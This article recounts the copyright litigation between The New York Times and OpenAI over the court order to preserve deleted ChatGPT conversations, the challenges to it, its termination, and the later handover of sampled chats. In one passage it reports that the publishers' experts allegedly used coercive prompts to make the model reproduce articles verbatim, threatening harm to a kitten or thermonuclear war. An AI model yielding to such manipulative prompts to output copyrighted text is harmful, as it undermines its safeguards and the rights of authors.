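# The New York Times v. OpenAI preservation order and the retention of deleted ChatGPT conversations

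## The lawsuit and OpenAI's deletion of chats, December 2023 to April 2025

On 13 May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The order came in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other news publishers, who said that the deletions destroyed evidence. OpenAI called the order a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people with no part in the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but in 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the company had obeyed the order. The dispute began in the first weeks of the lawsuit, when the lawyers exchanged letters about what OpenAI would keep.

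### Why users' chats are evidence

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in New York on 27 December 2023. According to Bloomberg's *New York Times Sues Microsoft, OpenAI for Copyright Breaches* (2023), the newspaper accused the companies of using millions of its articles to train chatbots and estimated the harm at billions of dollars. The evidence for the training claim is mostly in OpenAI's training data rather than in users' conversations.

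In its complaint, The New York Times (2023) also alleged that the models had "memorized" many of its articles in their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and that GPT-4 would produce near-verbatim copies of long passages when prompted. If ChatGPT gives a user the text of an article, the answer is itself an allegedly infringing copy, and that copy can be found in OpenAI's output log (its stored record of the user's prompts and the model's answers). During the dispute over deletion, Wang (2025) wrote in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that nobody disputed the relevance of the output logs as a whole.

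Other publishers brought similar suits. Eight regional newspapers led by the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, joined the Times in the dispute over output logs, and the Intercept and the publisher Ziff Davis joined later. Together they are called the News Plaintiffs. They also argued that OpenAI was liable for helping its users infringe, though the direct claim over ChatGPT's own answers did not depend on that theory. On 26 March 2025 the court allowed the theory to proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025) reported. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes the judge's reliance on the large number of examples, including more than 100 pages attached to the Times's complaint. The News Plaintiffs have since agreed to drop part of this theory, their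 "material contribution" claims against OpenAI, and the court dismissed those claims permanently, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

OpenAI replies that the examples are artificial. In a June 2025 filing, OpenAI (2025) said that the publishers had hired experts to manipulate its products, and pointed to prompts that threatened to murder a kitten and start a thermonuclear war unless the model completed an article word for word. It also quoted the publishers' side conceding at a September 2024 hearing that the Times's examples did not reflect how the "average user" used ChatGPT. So the parties disagree about how often ordinary people get news articles out of ChatGPT. Examples made for a lawsuit can show that copying is possible, but measuring how often it happens requires the output logs,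 so it matters whether the surviving logs resemble the deleted ones.

### What OpenAI kept and for how long

OpenAI's deletion rules differed by product. The table follows the company's own description in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) and, for Temporary Chat, its June 2025 filing. All the deletion periods had an exception for data that the law required OpenAI to keep.

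| Product | Who or what decided how long OpenAI kept a conversation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT (Free, Plus and Pro) | The user; by default OpenAI kept the chat | Within 30 days after the user deleted the chat or the account |
| Temporary Chat, a mode of consumer ChatGPT | The user, by choosing the mode | Gone from view on closing; purged within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user in the customer's workspace | Within 30 days for deleted or unsaved chats |
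| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's workspace administrators | Within 30 days for deleted chats |
| API, standard terms | A fixed period for logs | After 30 days |
| API with zero data retention (ZDR) | OpenAI logged no prompts or answers | Nothing to delete |

(Team is the plan that appears as Business in OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.)

Developers use OpenAI's API to build its models into their own products. A consumer ChatGPT conversation stays on OpenAI's systems until somebody decides to remove it, whereas standard API logs are deleted on a fixed schedule, whatever they contain. OpenAI told the court that API customers could not ask it to delete particular logs early. People's motives can therefore affect which consumer chats survive, but not which standard API logs do.

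OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. In its current documentation, *Your data*, the company calls them "abuse monitoring logs" and says it needs them to enforce its usage policies and limit harmful uses. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the output of automated classifiers. A user on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Openai data retention policy*, quoted similar wording, under which OpenAI may keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days "to identify abuse". Some API features also store what the documentation calls application state, the data they need to work. Files and saved conversation threads, for example, can remain until the customer deletes them.

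ZDR keeps customers' content out of the abuse monitoring logs. A business has to apply for it and get OpenAI's approval, and can then switch it on for its whole organization or for single projects. ZDR also overrides any request in a developer's code to save a response from the main text-generation services. Another option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps content out of the logs but leaves the storage features available.

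Features that OpenAI lists as ineligible for ZDR may still store application state. OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it also keeps images its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because it has a legal duty to report such material. For ordinary text, OpenAI promises to retain neither the prompt nor the answer once it has processed the request. A court can order a company to stop deleting records, but under ZDR there is no stored record to preserve, and the later Preservation Order did not affect such data.

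### The duty to preserve evidence

In a US civil lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial, a stage known as discovery. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 limits discovery to what is proportional, so a judge weighs the burden of a request against its likely benefit, along with the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the parties' resources and which of them has access to the information.

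The duty to preserve evidence begins once a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so that the evidence still exists when discovery starts. Under *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a much-cited 2003 decision of the same New York court, a company must then suspend its routine destruction of documents and put a "litigation hold" on relevant ones. For the Times's claims, the duty had begun by 27 December 2023 at the latest. Preservation only requires a party to keep evidence. Handing it to the other side, called production, is a separate step with its own arguments.

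Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. Rule 37(e) governs spoliation of electronic data. The judge asks whether the party should have preserved the data, whether it lost the data by failing to take reasonable steps, and whether other discovery can restore or replace what is missing. If it can, the judge cannot order a remedy under the rule. If it cannot and the loss has prejudiced the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that prejudice. Harsher penalties require a finding that the party acted with intent to deprive its opponent of the information, and even gross negligence does not meet that standard. With such a finding, the judge may presume that the lost data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or end the case with a dismissal or default judgment.

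"Reasonable steps" is a deliberately modest standard. Under the official notes to the rule's 2015 amendment, proportionality is one factor in judging whether steps were reasonable, so a company need not keep everything regardless of expense or burden. It is harder to say whether other conversations can replace the deleted ones. OpenAI maintained that it still had tens of billions of chats and that the deleted ones would only have added more of the same. If so, the loss matters little, but it matters a lot if people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled news were more likely to delete their chats.

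District Judge Sidney Stein presides over the case and decides major questions, such as which claims survive. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages discovery, including disputes over preservation. A party can object to her discovery rulings before Stein under Rule 72(a), but he may set a ruling aside only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. In April 2025, a federal judicial panel brought the News Plaintiffs' suits together with other copyright cases against OpenAI, and Stein and Wang kept their roles.

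### The letters of 2024

The Times's lawyers sent OpenAI a preservation letter on 23 January 2024, less than a month after filing suit. According to a later motion for sanctions that quoted the letter (News Plaintiffs, 2026), it covered documents related to "user requests, traffic, or behavior" and output generated by the models, including output that repeated training material. The quoted passage does not specifically mention deleted chats, but a user's conversation with ChatGPT fits both descriptions.

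On 29 February, OpenAI answered the Times's request to preserve model output. It described its retention practices for ChatGPT and the API and refused to suspend them, saying that it would continue to delete some output. It said that placing all ChatGPT inputs and outputs on indefinite retention would be "inappropriate, overly burdensome, not proportional, and not feasible". Neither side took the disagreement to the judge for almost eleven months.

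As discovery continued in May and June 2024, the publishers formally requested documents about the models' outputs and asked to inspect chat logs related to the Times's content. The parties also began to discuss sampling the logs, since no expert could read tens of billions of conversations. In November OpenAI sent another letter restating its retention policies, and in December the Times and the Daily News group objected to those policies.

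### The January 2025 motion and hearing

On 13 January 2025 the News Plaintiffs asked Wang to order OpenAI to preserve its output logs from then on, including those containing their content. OpenAI replied three days later. It called the request "extraordinary" and disproportionate to the needs of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). OpenAI also said it couldn't keep only the chats that mentioned the publishers' work, because it had no existing technology for picking them out. In 2026 the News Plaintiffs alleged that this was false.

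Wang heard argument on 22 January. She asked the lawyers to suppose that a user gets round the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete all their searches. "Isn't that directly the problem?" she asked. Such deletions would bias the retained chats, and a bigger sample would not fix this because the deleted chats would be missing from the whole pool. At this stage, though, this was a supposition, and nobody had compared deleted chats with retained ones.

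She then looked for a compromise. According to her later account of the hearing in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she asked OpenAI whether it could segregate the data of users who had requested deletion, or anonymize it to meet their privacy concerns. She asked for the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI resisted what its side called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world that provide for deletion. It also told the court that the conversations it had failed to retain were only a "fraction" of consumer conversations, without saying how large a fraction.

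The News Plaintiffs lost the motion. Wang refused to compel "wholesale preservation". She ordered the parties to keep conferring about the "privacy and technological considerations" the request raised (quoted in OpenAI's *News Plaintiffs' Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter*, 2025). OpenAI read the refusal as permission to continue with its stated policies. That reading is understandable but goes somewhat too far, because the refusal to order the preservation of everything did not release OpenAI from its ordinary duty to preserve relevant evidence, and Wang regarded her question about segregation as unanswered. The refusal does make it harder to argue that OpenAI's practices in the following months were unreasonable.

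### Who delayed?

Each side has accused the other of delay. In a letter to Wang of 14 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) disputed the publishers' statement that they had learned of its retention practices "for the first time" on 15 November 2024. OpenAI said it had told the Times's lawyers in February 2024, and that one of their firms also represented the Daily News group. In its June 2025 filing, it added that the Times neither responded nor objected for ten months. It also cited the Center for Investigative Reporting's complaint of June 2024, in which the Center acknowledged that OpenAI lacked conversations "whose storage users have affirmatively disabled". And it blamed the News Plaintiffs for taking almost six months to propose a way of sampling the chats it did have.

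The News Plaintiffs argue that the law required OpenAI to suspend routine deletion when the suit began, and that the letter of January 2024 was only a reminder. Their 2026 motion also cites an email from the Times to OpenAI dated 5 March 2024, five days after OpenAI's letter. If that email was a reply, OpenAI's claim that the Times did not respond is wrong.

The February letter makes it hard to accept that the Times's lawyers first learned of the deletions in November, and the January letter makes it equally hard to accept OpenAI's suggestion that the demand to preserve output came without warning in December. The duty to preserve evidence, however, falls on whoever holds it and does not lapse because an opponent is slow to complain. The delay is instead relevant to whether OpenAI's steps were reasonable, given what it had disclosed and how little the publishers had objected.

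Talks after the January hearing did not lead to an agreement. The News Plaintiffs filed another motion asking OpenAI to identify the logs it had destroyed, and on 31 March 2025 OpenAI gave them, under seal, the volume of consumer conversations deleted since the suit began. According to News Plaintiffs' *Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter* (2025), OpenAI refused to give figures for Enterprise or the API. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote again on 2 April and followed up on 18 April to seek a reply.

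On 30 April Stein ordered every party in the combined litigation to take "reasonable steps to preserve all evidence that may be relevant". A footnote to the order left the existing dispute over output logs unresolved. That evening a lawyer for the publishers cited the order and asked OpenAI to confirm that it would immediately stop deleting potentially relevant logs. OpenAI's lawyer replied shortly before midnight that the company was already taking reasonable steps, and pointed to the footnote. A week later the News Plaintiffs went back to court.

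## The May 2025 preservation order and OpenAI's failed challenge

### The publishers' renewed request

On 7 May 2025 the News Plaintiffs asked Judge Stein for permission to send Magistrate Judge Wang a supplemental letter about the deletions, and attached the proposed letter. Their expert, Lillian Dai, had compared the deletion figures OpenAI supplied in March with metadata on the consumer conversations it still held. She stated what share of conversations OpenAI was destroying in the month after the Times sued, and also singled out late October 2024 and early January, but her figures are not public.

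OpenAI opposed the request the next day. It called the dispute "cherry-picked", complained that the publishers had not conferred with it first, and pointed out that Wang had already refused "wholesale preservation". It did not discuss Dai's figures. The letter appeared on the docket on 12 May, and Wang issued the Preservation Order on 13 May.

OpenAI later protested that it had no opportunity to answer the letter's most serious accusation, that it had deleted large batches of chats in response to events in the lawsuit. This complaint is only partly fair, because OpenAI had known of the proposed letter for almost a week and had used its response to argue about procedure, though that is normal when a court has not yet accepted a letter. OpenAI denied the accusation on 14 May and again in a sworn declaration. Its explanation for the changes in deletion volume is also under seal, so outsiders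 cannot judge it.

Wang planned to hear both sides, and the *Amended Order* of the same day (Wang, 2025) called for further briefs on 16 and 23 May and a hearing on possible spoliation motions on 27 May. OpenAI had to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations in the meantime.

### What Wang ordered

In her *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on until she ordered otherwise. This applied whether OpenAI would have deleted the data at a user's request or because of "numerous privacy laws and regulations", a phrase she took from OpenAI's side at the January hearing. She issued the order because OpenAI still had not told her whether it would segregate deleted chats without one, and because the publishers' letter suggested that the volume of deletions was significant.

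The order required OpenAI to keep the data but not to hand it over. Wang later explained that its purpose was to find out whether the deleted chats differed materially from the retained ones, which would matter if the publishers sought sanctions for spoliation. OpenAI told users that it held the data in a separate, secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

The order could not bring back chats that OpenAI had already purged, but it probably covered some that users had deleted in the preceding weeks and OpenAI still had. OpenAI later said the data it was holding dated from April to September 2025.

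Wang named no products in the order. Its coverage became clearer at the hearing on 27 May and in the notice OpenAI published on 5 June.

| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, including Temporary Chat | Yes | The main subject of the dispute |
| ChatGPT Team | Yes, according to OpenAI's notice | Not explained in the notice |
| API, standard terms | Yes | Wang declined to exempt it on 27 May |
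| ChatGPT Enterprise | No | Wang excluded it on 27 May |
| ChatGPT Edu | No | On OpenAI's list of unaffected products |
| API with zero data retention | No | OpenAI never stores the data |

It is a little unclear whether the order covered ChatGPT Team. Two days before the notice, OpenAI told Stein that the order was limited to the API and consumer ChatGPT, which it defined as Free, Plus and Pro. It also described the data it was preserving as text prompts and outputs.

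### Why the API stayed in

OpenAI objected in particular to including the API. Wang was worried about users who delete incriminating chats, but API customers cannot choose which logs to delete. OpenAI also said the publishers had never explained why developers of products such as translation apps and legal research tools would use the API to read their articles.

OpenAI is right that selective deletion is no reason to keep API logs, but there is another reason to keep them. OpenAI normally purges every standard API log, so no older logs remain to sample, and consumer chats are a poor substitute because people use the API for other things. If a product built on the API gave its users news articles, the evidence would soon disappear. The publishers would still have needed some grounds for thinking that such products existed. Wang did not discuss the API separately in her written orders of 13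 and 16 May.

OpenAI could also lose business because of the order. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, called the order a "massive competitive disadvantage" because paying API customers could move to a provider whose retention policy no court had overridden. According to OpenAI, the Times's own customer agreement of June 2023 barred OpenAI from logging or retaining certain Times conversations.

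### Do deleted chats differ from retained ones?

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider in a letter of 14 May. Wang (2025) refused in her *Order* of 16 May, but "without prejudice", which left OpenAI free to ask again. A party seeking reconsideration must point to facts or law that the judge overlooked, and she found none. She also remarked that OpenAI, which she had asked in January why it could not segregate deleted chats, had at last answered that it was taking steps to do so.

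OpenAI's main argument was still that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions it had retained. Wang replied that OpenAI was assuming no material difference between the deleted and retained chats. She repeated her January hypothetical about a user who evades the paywall and then has the chats deleted, and wrote that OpenAI had not addressed it.

In a longer brief on 23 May, OpenAI (2025) called the hypothetical "pure speculation". The publishers had not identified any outside user who had obtained their paywalled articles through ChatGPT, let alone one who had then deleted the chat. OpenAI relied on a 2010 New York decision, *In re Application of Chevron*, under which courts ordinarily should not order preservation without "some substantial basis for believing that it would serve a useful purpose". It also cited *Griffith v. TikTok*, a 2024 case in which a California federal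 court declined to sanction TikTok for keeping to a two-week retention period. That court considered the cost of a change, the privacy concerns and TikTok's offer of sampled data.

The publishers did lack direct evidence, but the best evidence would have been the deleted chats, which OpenAI was purging and the publishers could not see. That is a good reason to keep deleted chats long enough to compare them with the others, but a much weaker one to keep them until the end of the case. The TikTok decision gives OpenAI limited help because that court had to decide whether to punish past deletions, not whether to prevent new ones.

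If an expert samples only retained chats, the size of the error depends on *d*, the share of chats that users delete, and *k*, the rate of Times text in deleted chats divided by the rate in retained ones. The true rate across all chats is 1 + *d*(*k* − 1) times the retained rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users delete 10% of chats and that deleted chats contain Times text five times as often as retained ones. The true rate is then 1 + 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 1.4 times the retained rate, so the expert would understate it by about 29%. If the rates in deleted and retained chats are equal, there is no error.

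| Share deleted (*d*) | Relative rate in deleted chats (*k*) | True rate, if the retained rate is 1 | Error from sampling only retained chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.00 | None |
| 10% | 5 | 1.40 | 29% too low |
| 1% | 5 | 1.04 | 4% too low |
| 30% | 5 | 2.20 | 55% too low |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 5% too high |

The publishers knew how many chats had been deleted, but nobody had measured *k*. If users delete very few chats, even a strong tendency to delete the incriminating ones barely affects the result. Wang therefore had reason to consider how many chats users deleted as well as why they deleted them.

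The publishers had suggested that 0.006% of the conversations might bear on their claims, and OpenAI argued that this implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% did not. In November 2025 OpenAI (2025) gave the publishers' estimate as 0.001% to 0.006%, this time of a set of 20 million conversations. OpenAI's inference is fair, and it means keeping roughly 17,000 chats for each one that might matter. But OpenAI also said that a search of all its chats would involve more than 60 billion records, and 0.006% of 60 billion is 3.6 million. The percentage does not help with the question of bias either, since Times text could be very rare in both pools and still be five times as common in one of them.

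### Burden and privacy

OpenAI told Wang on 23 May that preserving everything, for all users and products, would mean rebuilding parts of its core data infrastructure, which it expected to take months of engineering time at a cost that is not public. It was already copying some consumer chats into a segregated database. According to OpenAI, Wang limited the order at the 27 May hearing to the consumer and API data it had already managed to preserve. This removed much of the engineering burden, yet OpenAI's June objection still said the order would "on its face" require the same infrastructure project.

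The privacy argument was stronger. OpenAI described people using ChatGPT to draw up household budgets, write wedding vows and develop business plans, and said that the order stopped it from honouring a user's wish to delete a chat about a relative's health or immigration status. It compared the publishers' demand to making Google stop all Gmail users from deleting emails because some of them might have sent copies of a copyrighted article. The comparison fits the users well, since most of them have nothing to do with the lawsuit. It is less convincing as a defence of OpenAI, because the Gmail users do the copying themselves, whereas the Times alleges that ChatGPT's own answers infringe its copyright.

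Wang tried to calm these fears at the hearing. According to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), she repeated that the user data would not become public and said the order was "not forever". She suggested that OpenAI point worried customers to her remarks in the transcript. She also backed OpenAI's proposal to compare samples of the chats, but kept the order in force while the parties worked out the details.

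### The conflict with European law

Wang overrode privacy laws without examining any particular one. She wrote that such laws "might require" deletion, and three days later she still described proportionality as an open question. Her wording was more cautious than Willison's reading of it, which was that the possible need for evidence outweighed OpenAI's need to comply with those laws.

The order's most obvious potential conflict is with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. One exception covers legal obligations, but only those under EU or member state law, so a New York court order does not qualify by itself. Another covers data needed for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims", and its wording is not limited to claims in European courts. This exception looks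 like OpenAI's best defence for keeping the chats, but it applies only where keeping the data is necessary. A regulator could reasonably ask why comparing samples required OpenAI to keep every deleted European chat for months. Article 48 separately restricts the enforcement of foreign court orders to transfer or disclose personal data, so it applies more naturally to an order to produce the chats than to an order to preserve them.

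OpenAI did not say that the order broke European law. It told Wang that wholesale preservation "complicates" its efforts to comply with privacy laws around the world. Asked in its own notice to users whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI did not answer yes or no, but said that it had to follow the law and that the Times's demand did not fit its privacy standards. Saying yes might have exposed OpenAI to action by European regulators, since it was the one keeping the data. When the parties later ended the order, they made separate arrangements for European chats.

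### Users who tried to intervene

Two users asked to join the case to object. On 19 May Bramble (2025), in *Motion to Intervene by Jason Bramble, President of Spark Innovations Corp*, said that his software consulting company used ChatGPT to help draft source code and patent applications, and that its chats contained trade secrets. He argued that neither the publishers nor OpenAI represented business users like his company. He asked Wang to exclude the data of people outside the lawsuit, or at least make OpenAI notify them and let them opt out. Wang denied the motion on 29 May because a corporation must have a lawyer in federal court and Bramble was not one. She did not rule on his proposals.

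Aidan Hunt, who represented himself, filed a two-page motion on 6 June. He claimed a constitutional privacy interest in his chats and a contractual right to their deletion, and accused Wang of creating a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang (2025) denied the motion in her *Order* of 20 June because he had not set out a claim or defence as the rules require, and because his privacy questions were collateral to a copyright case. She also found that his fear of disclosure depended on later events, since the order did not give the publishers any chats. She rejected the accusation of mass surveillance, writing that "[t]he judiciary is not a law enforcement agency".

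Wang also declined to find the motion timely, because the publishers had raised the deletions in January and February. This seems harsh, since she had refused wholesale preservation after the January hearing and an ordinary user had little reason to object until she changed course in May. Hunt's prediction that the publishers would eventually receive users' chats was also partly right, although the chats they received came from those OpenAI had retained anyway. Wang added that only a party can object to a magistrate judge's order under Rule 72. In practice, users had to rely on OpenAI to defend their privacy, even though OpenAI had its own interest in what the deleted chats might show.

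### The objection to Judge Stein

On 3 June, OpenAI filed an objection under Rule 72 with Stein, the district judge in the same court. The company told users that it had "appealed", and the reporters Kaur and Kalia used the same word, but an appeal would have gone to a higher court. OpenAI argued that the order was contrary to law because it served no useful purpose, imposed a disproportionate burden, and rested on false premises. On the last point, it said that the publishers had invented the story of deletions prompted by the lawsuit and had left out how long they had known of OpenAI's practices. Wang had written of data that OpenAI "has been destroying", but the reasons she gave were the volume of deletions and OpenAI's failure to say whether it would segregate the data, neither of which depends on why OpenAI deleted anything.

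OpenAI also made its case in public. On 5 June its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the publishers' demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and said that it conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the request "sets a bad precedent". Kaur and Kalia reported that the Times declined to comment. In another post, which Willison quotes, Altman proposed an "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Such a privilege would help users resist disclosure of their chats, but it would not by itself have allowed OpenAI to delete them, because parties to a lawsuit normally have to preserve privileged documents too.

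*News Orgs Urge Court To Stick With OpenAI Evidence Order* (Weld, 2025) reports that the publishers urged Stein in mid-June to keep the order. MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In* quotes their arguments at more length. They said that no data was leaving OpenAI, that its privacy policy already allowed it to retain data where the law required, and that a company storing tens of billions of chats was overstating the burden. They also complained that, after the lawsuit began, OpenAI had introduced filters to make their articles harder to elicit. If so, newer chats cannot fully replace the older ones OpenAI had purged. But this also weakens the case for the order, because it could only save chats that OpenAI had not yet purged, and the filters would have made Times text rarer in those.

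In an *Order* of 20 June, Stein (2025) agreed to hear oral argument, which took place on 26 June after a tutorial on the technology. He denied OpenAI's objection the same day for reasons he gave orally, according to MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their data because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights.

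Under Rule 72, Stein had to decide only whether Wang had clearly erred or misapplied the law. He could therefore accept the inference that deleted chats contained more news articles without deciding whether it was correct, which neither side had yet offered a measurement to show. The order stayed in force, and OpenAI kept storing chats its users thought they had deleted.

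## The end of the order and the handover of 20 million retained chats

### Testing the deleted chats

Before Stein upheld the order in June, Wang had already told the parties to measure what Stein was willing to infer. At the 27 May hearing, she backed OpenAI's idea of searching samples from two pools of chats and comparing how often the search terms appeared. She also said she was "absolutely not" interested in making OpenAI give the publishers any data it had begun keeping under her order. Two days later, she ordered the parties to start with OpenAI's "30-day tables" of consumer chats, which News Plaintiffs describe as searchable tables where OpenAI holds conversations before deleting or compressing them.

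OpenAI's unsigned draft procedure from early June, listed as the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order re* (2025), called for two random samples of five million rows each, where a row contains a prompt and ChatGPT's answer. Both samples would come from the segregated data and cover US users of Free, Plus and Pro between 14 April and 14 May 2025. The control sample would exclude Temporary Chats and anything a user had deleted, while the test sample would draw on every row. OpenAI would anonymize the rows and search the prompts for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall". The publishers' outside lawyers would get a count of hits for each term, but no chats.

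Mixing retained chats into the test sample is useful because the gap between the two hit rates is then a direct estimate of the error an expert would make by sampling only retained chats.

Five million rows might still be too few to detect a small bias. If prompts matched at the publishers' upper estimate for relevant conversations, 0.006%, each sample would contain about 300 hits, and chance alone would often produce a gap of 8% between them. A true excess of 4% would be hard to distinguish from chance, though one of 40% would be obvious. At a match rate of 0.001%, each sample would contain about 50 hits, and even a 40% excess would be hard to confirm. Keyword hits could be more common than this, which would make a small bias easier to detect.

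OpenAI's plan to search only the prompts is a bigger weakness. The search would miss a user who pasted in a headline and got back a Times article, unless the prompt also included the newspaper's name or domain, but it would count someone who asked for help with the New York Times crossword.

If the publishers did not claim a material difference, the Preservation Order would end. If they claimed one and OpenAI disputed it, Wang would decide. A ruling for OpenAI would end the order and let the company recover what it had spent on keeping the consumer data since the parties reported their results. OpenAI's draft had no provision for a ruling for the publishers. In that case, the order would presumably have stayed in force, and the publishers would have had better grounds for a spoliation motion.

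OpenAI searched the tables for this exercise. The publishers discuss the results in their 2026 sanctions motion, but the findings are redacted in the public copy. The later agreement to end the order doesn't indicate what they were either, because each side had reasons to compromise regardless of the results.

### The October stipulation

On 9 October, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York entered the agreement as the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). It ended OpenAI's duty to preserve and segregate new output logs as of 26 September. OpenAI could go back to its usual deletion rules for most users.

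OpenAI must continue to preserve the data it had segregated before 26 September, except for chats from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The parties gave no reason for the exception, but it was presumably European privacy law. The exception depends on where the user made the request, so it covers an American's chats in Paris but not a French user's in New York. It permits OpenAI to delete the European chats but does not require it to. However, once the publishers had agreed to do without those chats, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue under the GDPR that it needed them for a legal claim.

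Under the third term, OpenAI must keep preserving output logs, including new ones, from accounts associated with 89 web domains chosen by the publishers, wherever the requests come from. It must also discuss adding more domains if the publishers ask. Many of the domains look like small news sites, such as nynewsdaily.org and worldnewsera.com, but the list also includes the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald and the social network Parler. The parties did not explain the choice. The publishers may have suspected some of these sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite their articles, which would make these logs much more promising evidence than a random user's chats.

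The stipulation applies only to the segregated tables and does not change either side's duties under Rule 37(e), so the publishers could still seek sanctions for chats OpenAI had already deleted.

Willison (2025) called the news "a relief", but quoted a press report that the saved chats would "still be accessible". That wording could mislead users, because the agreement requires OpenAI to preserve the chats and gives the publishers no access to them.

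In an update to its notice on 22 October, OpenAI described what remained as "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". The April date probably reflects the 30-day deletion window, since the order also covered chats that were awaiting deletion when it arrived on 13 May. The sampling draft supports this inference because its data begins on 14 April, exactly 30 days before 14 May.

OpenAI probably still holds the segregated data. It said in October 2025 that it would not turn the data over to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time". It has not since updated the notice or announced that it deleted the data, and the stipulation has no end date.

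### Twenty million chats from a different pool

The chats the publishers eventually received came from the tens of billions of older conversations OpenAI had retained in the ordinary way, not from the segregated chats. The two sets do not overlap in time.

| | Segregated data | 20 million sample |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the chats | April to September 2025 | December 2022 to November 2024 |
| Why OpenAI still had them | The Preservation Order | Ordinary retention of chats users had not deleted |
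| Deleted and Temporary Chats | Included | Excluded |
| API logs | Included | Excluded |
| Handed to the publishers | No | Yes, after de-identification |

The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also leaves out Enterprise chats, and OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists Edu and Business chats as excluded too.

The parties settled on a sample because OpenAI said it could not readily search the whole archive. In a brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses conversations before moving them to offline storage, where only limited metadata, such as the date, remains searchable. To find every chat that mentioned the Times, its engineers would have to decompress and process billions of conversations. The publishers later disputed OpenAI's account of what it could search.

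On 20 May 2025 the publishers proposed a sampling method that would have meant a sample of more than 1.4 billion chats. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. In July the publishers asked Wang to order a sample of 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI replied that 20 million was "surely more than enough" (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). The publishers accepted the smaller number but reserved the right to ask for more. In August they sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations they had picked using metadata, and OpenAI began retrieving and de-identifying them.

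The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats related to their works. At that rate, 20 million chats would include between 200 and 1,200 relevant ones, and 120 million would include six times as many. The smaller sample is enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 14% at the low end of that range and 6% at the high end. It is much less useful for comparing individual newspapers, months or models, because each would have only a few relevant chats.

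### The whole sample or only the hits?

On 14 October the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to producing the entire sample. OpenAI refused and offered instead to find the conversations relevant to their claims. The publishers went to Wang the next day and accused OpenAI of having "reneged" on an agreement. OpenAI said the parties had agreed only on which chats to search and had not yet discussed which to hand over.

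At the end of October OpenAI set out its alternative in detail. The parties would search the sample for agreed terms and use n-gram matching to find runs of words that also appear in the publishers' articles. OpenAI would produce the hits under confidentiality protections. For everything else, it would use automated classifiers to report what people used ChatGPT for, without showing anyone their conversations.

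This would have protected the privacy of nearly everyone in the sample, and OpenAI pointed out that the parties already used the same techniques elsewhere in the case. But n-gram matching often misses close paraphrases, and the publishers would have had to trust searches run by their opponent. Data Privacy and Security Insider describes such an offer as "control-shifting", because the party with the search tools also controls what counts as a match. The publishers also objected on "work product" grounds that their choice of searches could reveal their lawyers' strategy. OpenAI complained that the publishers never developed this objection or explained why its proposal would fail.

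Wang granted the publishers' motion in an order dated 7 November and docketed on 10 November. OpenAI had to produce all 20 million chats by 14 November or within seven days of finishing the de-identification. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not explained how its users' privacy was at risk given the existing protective order, which restricts the use of confidential evidence.

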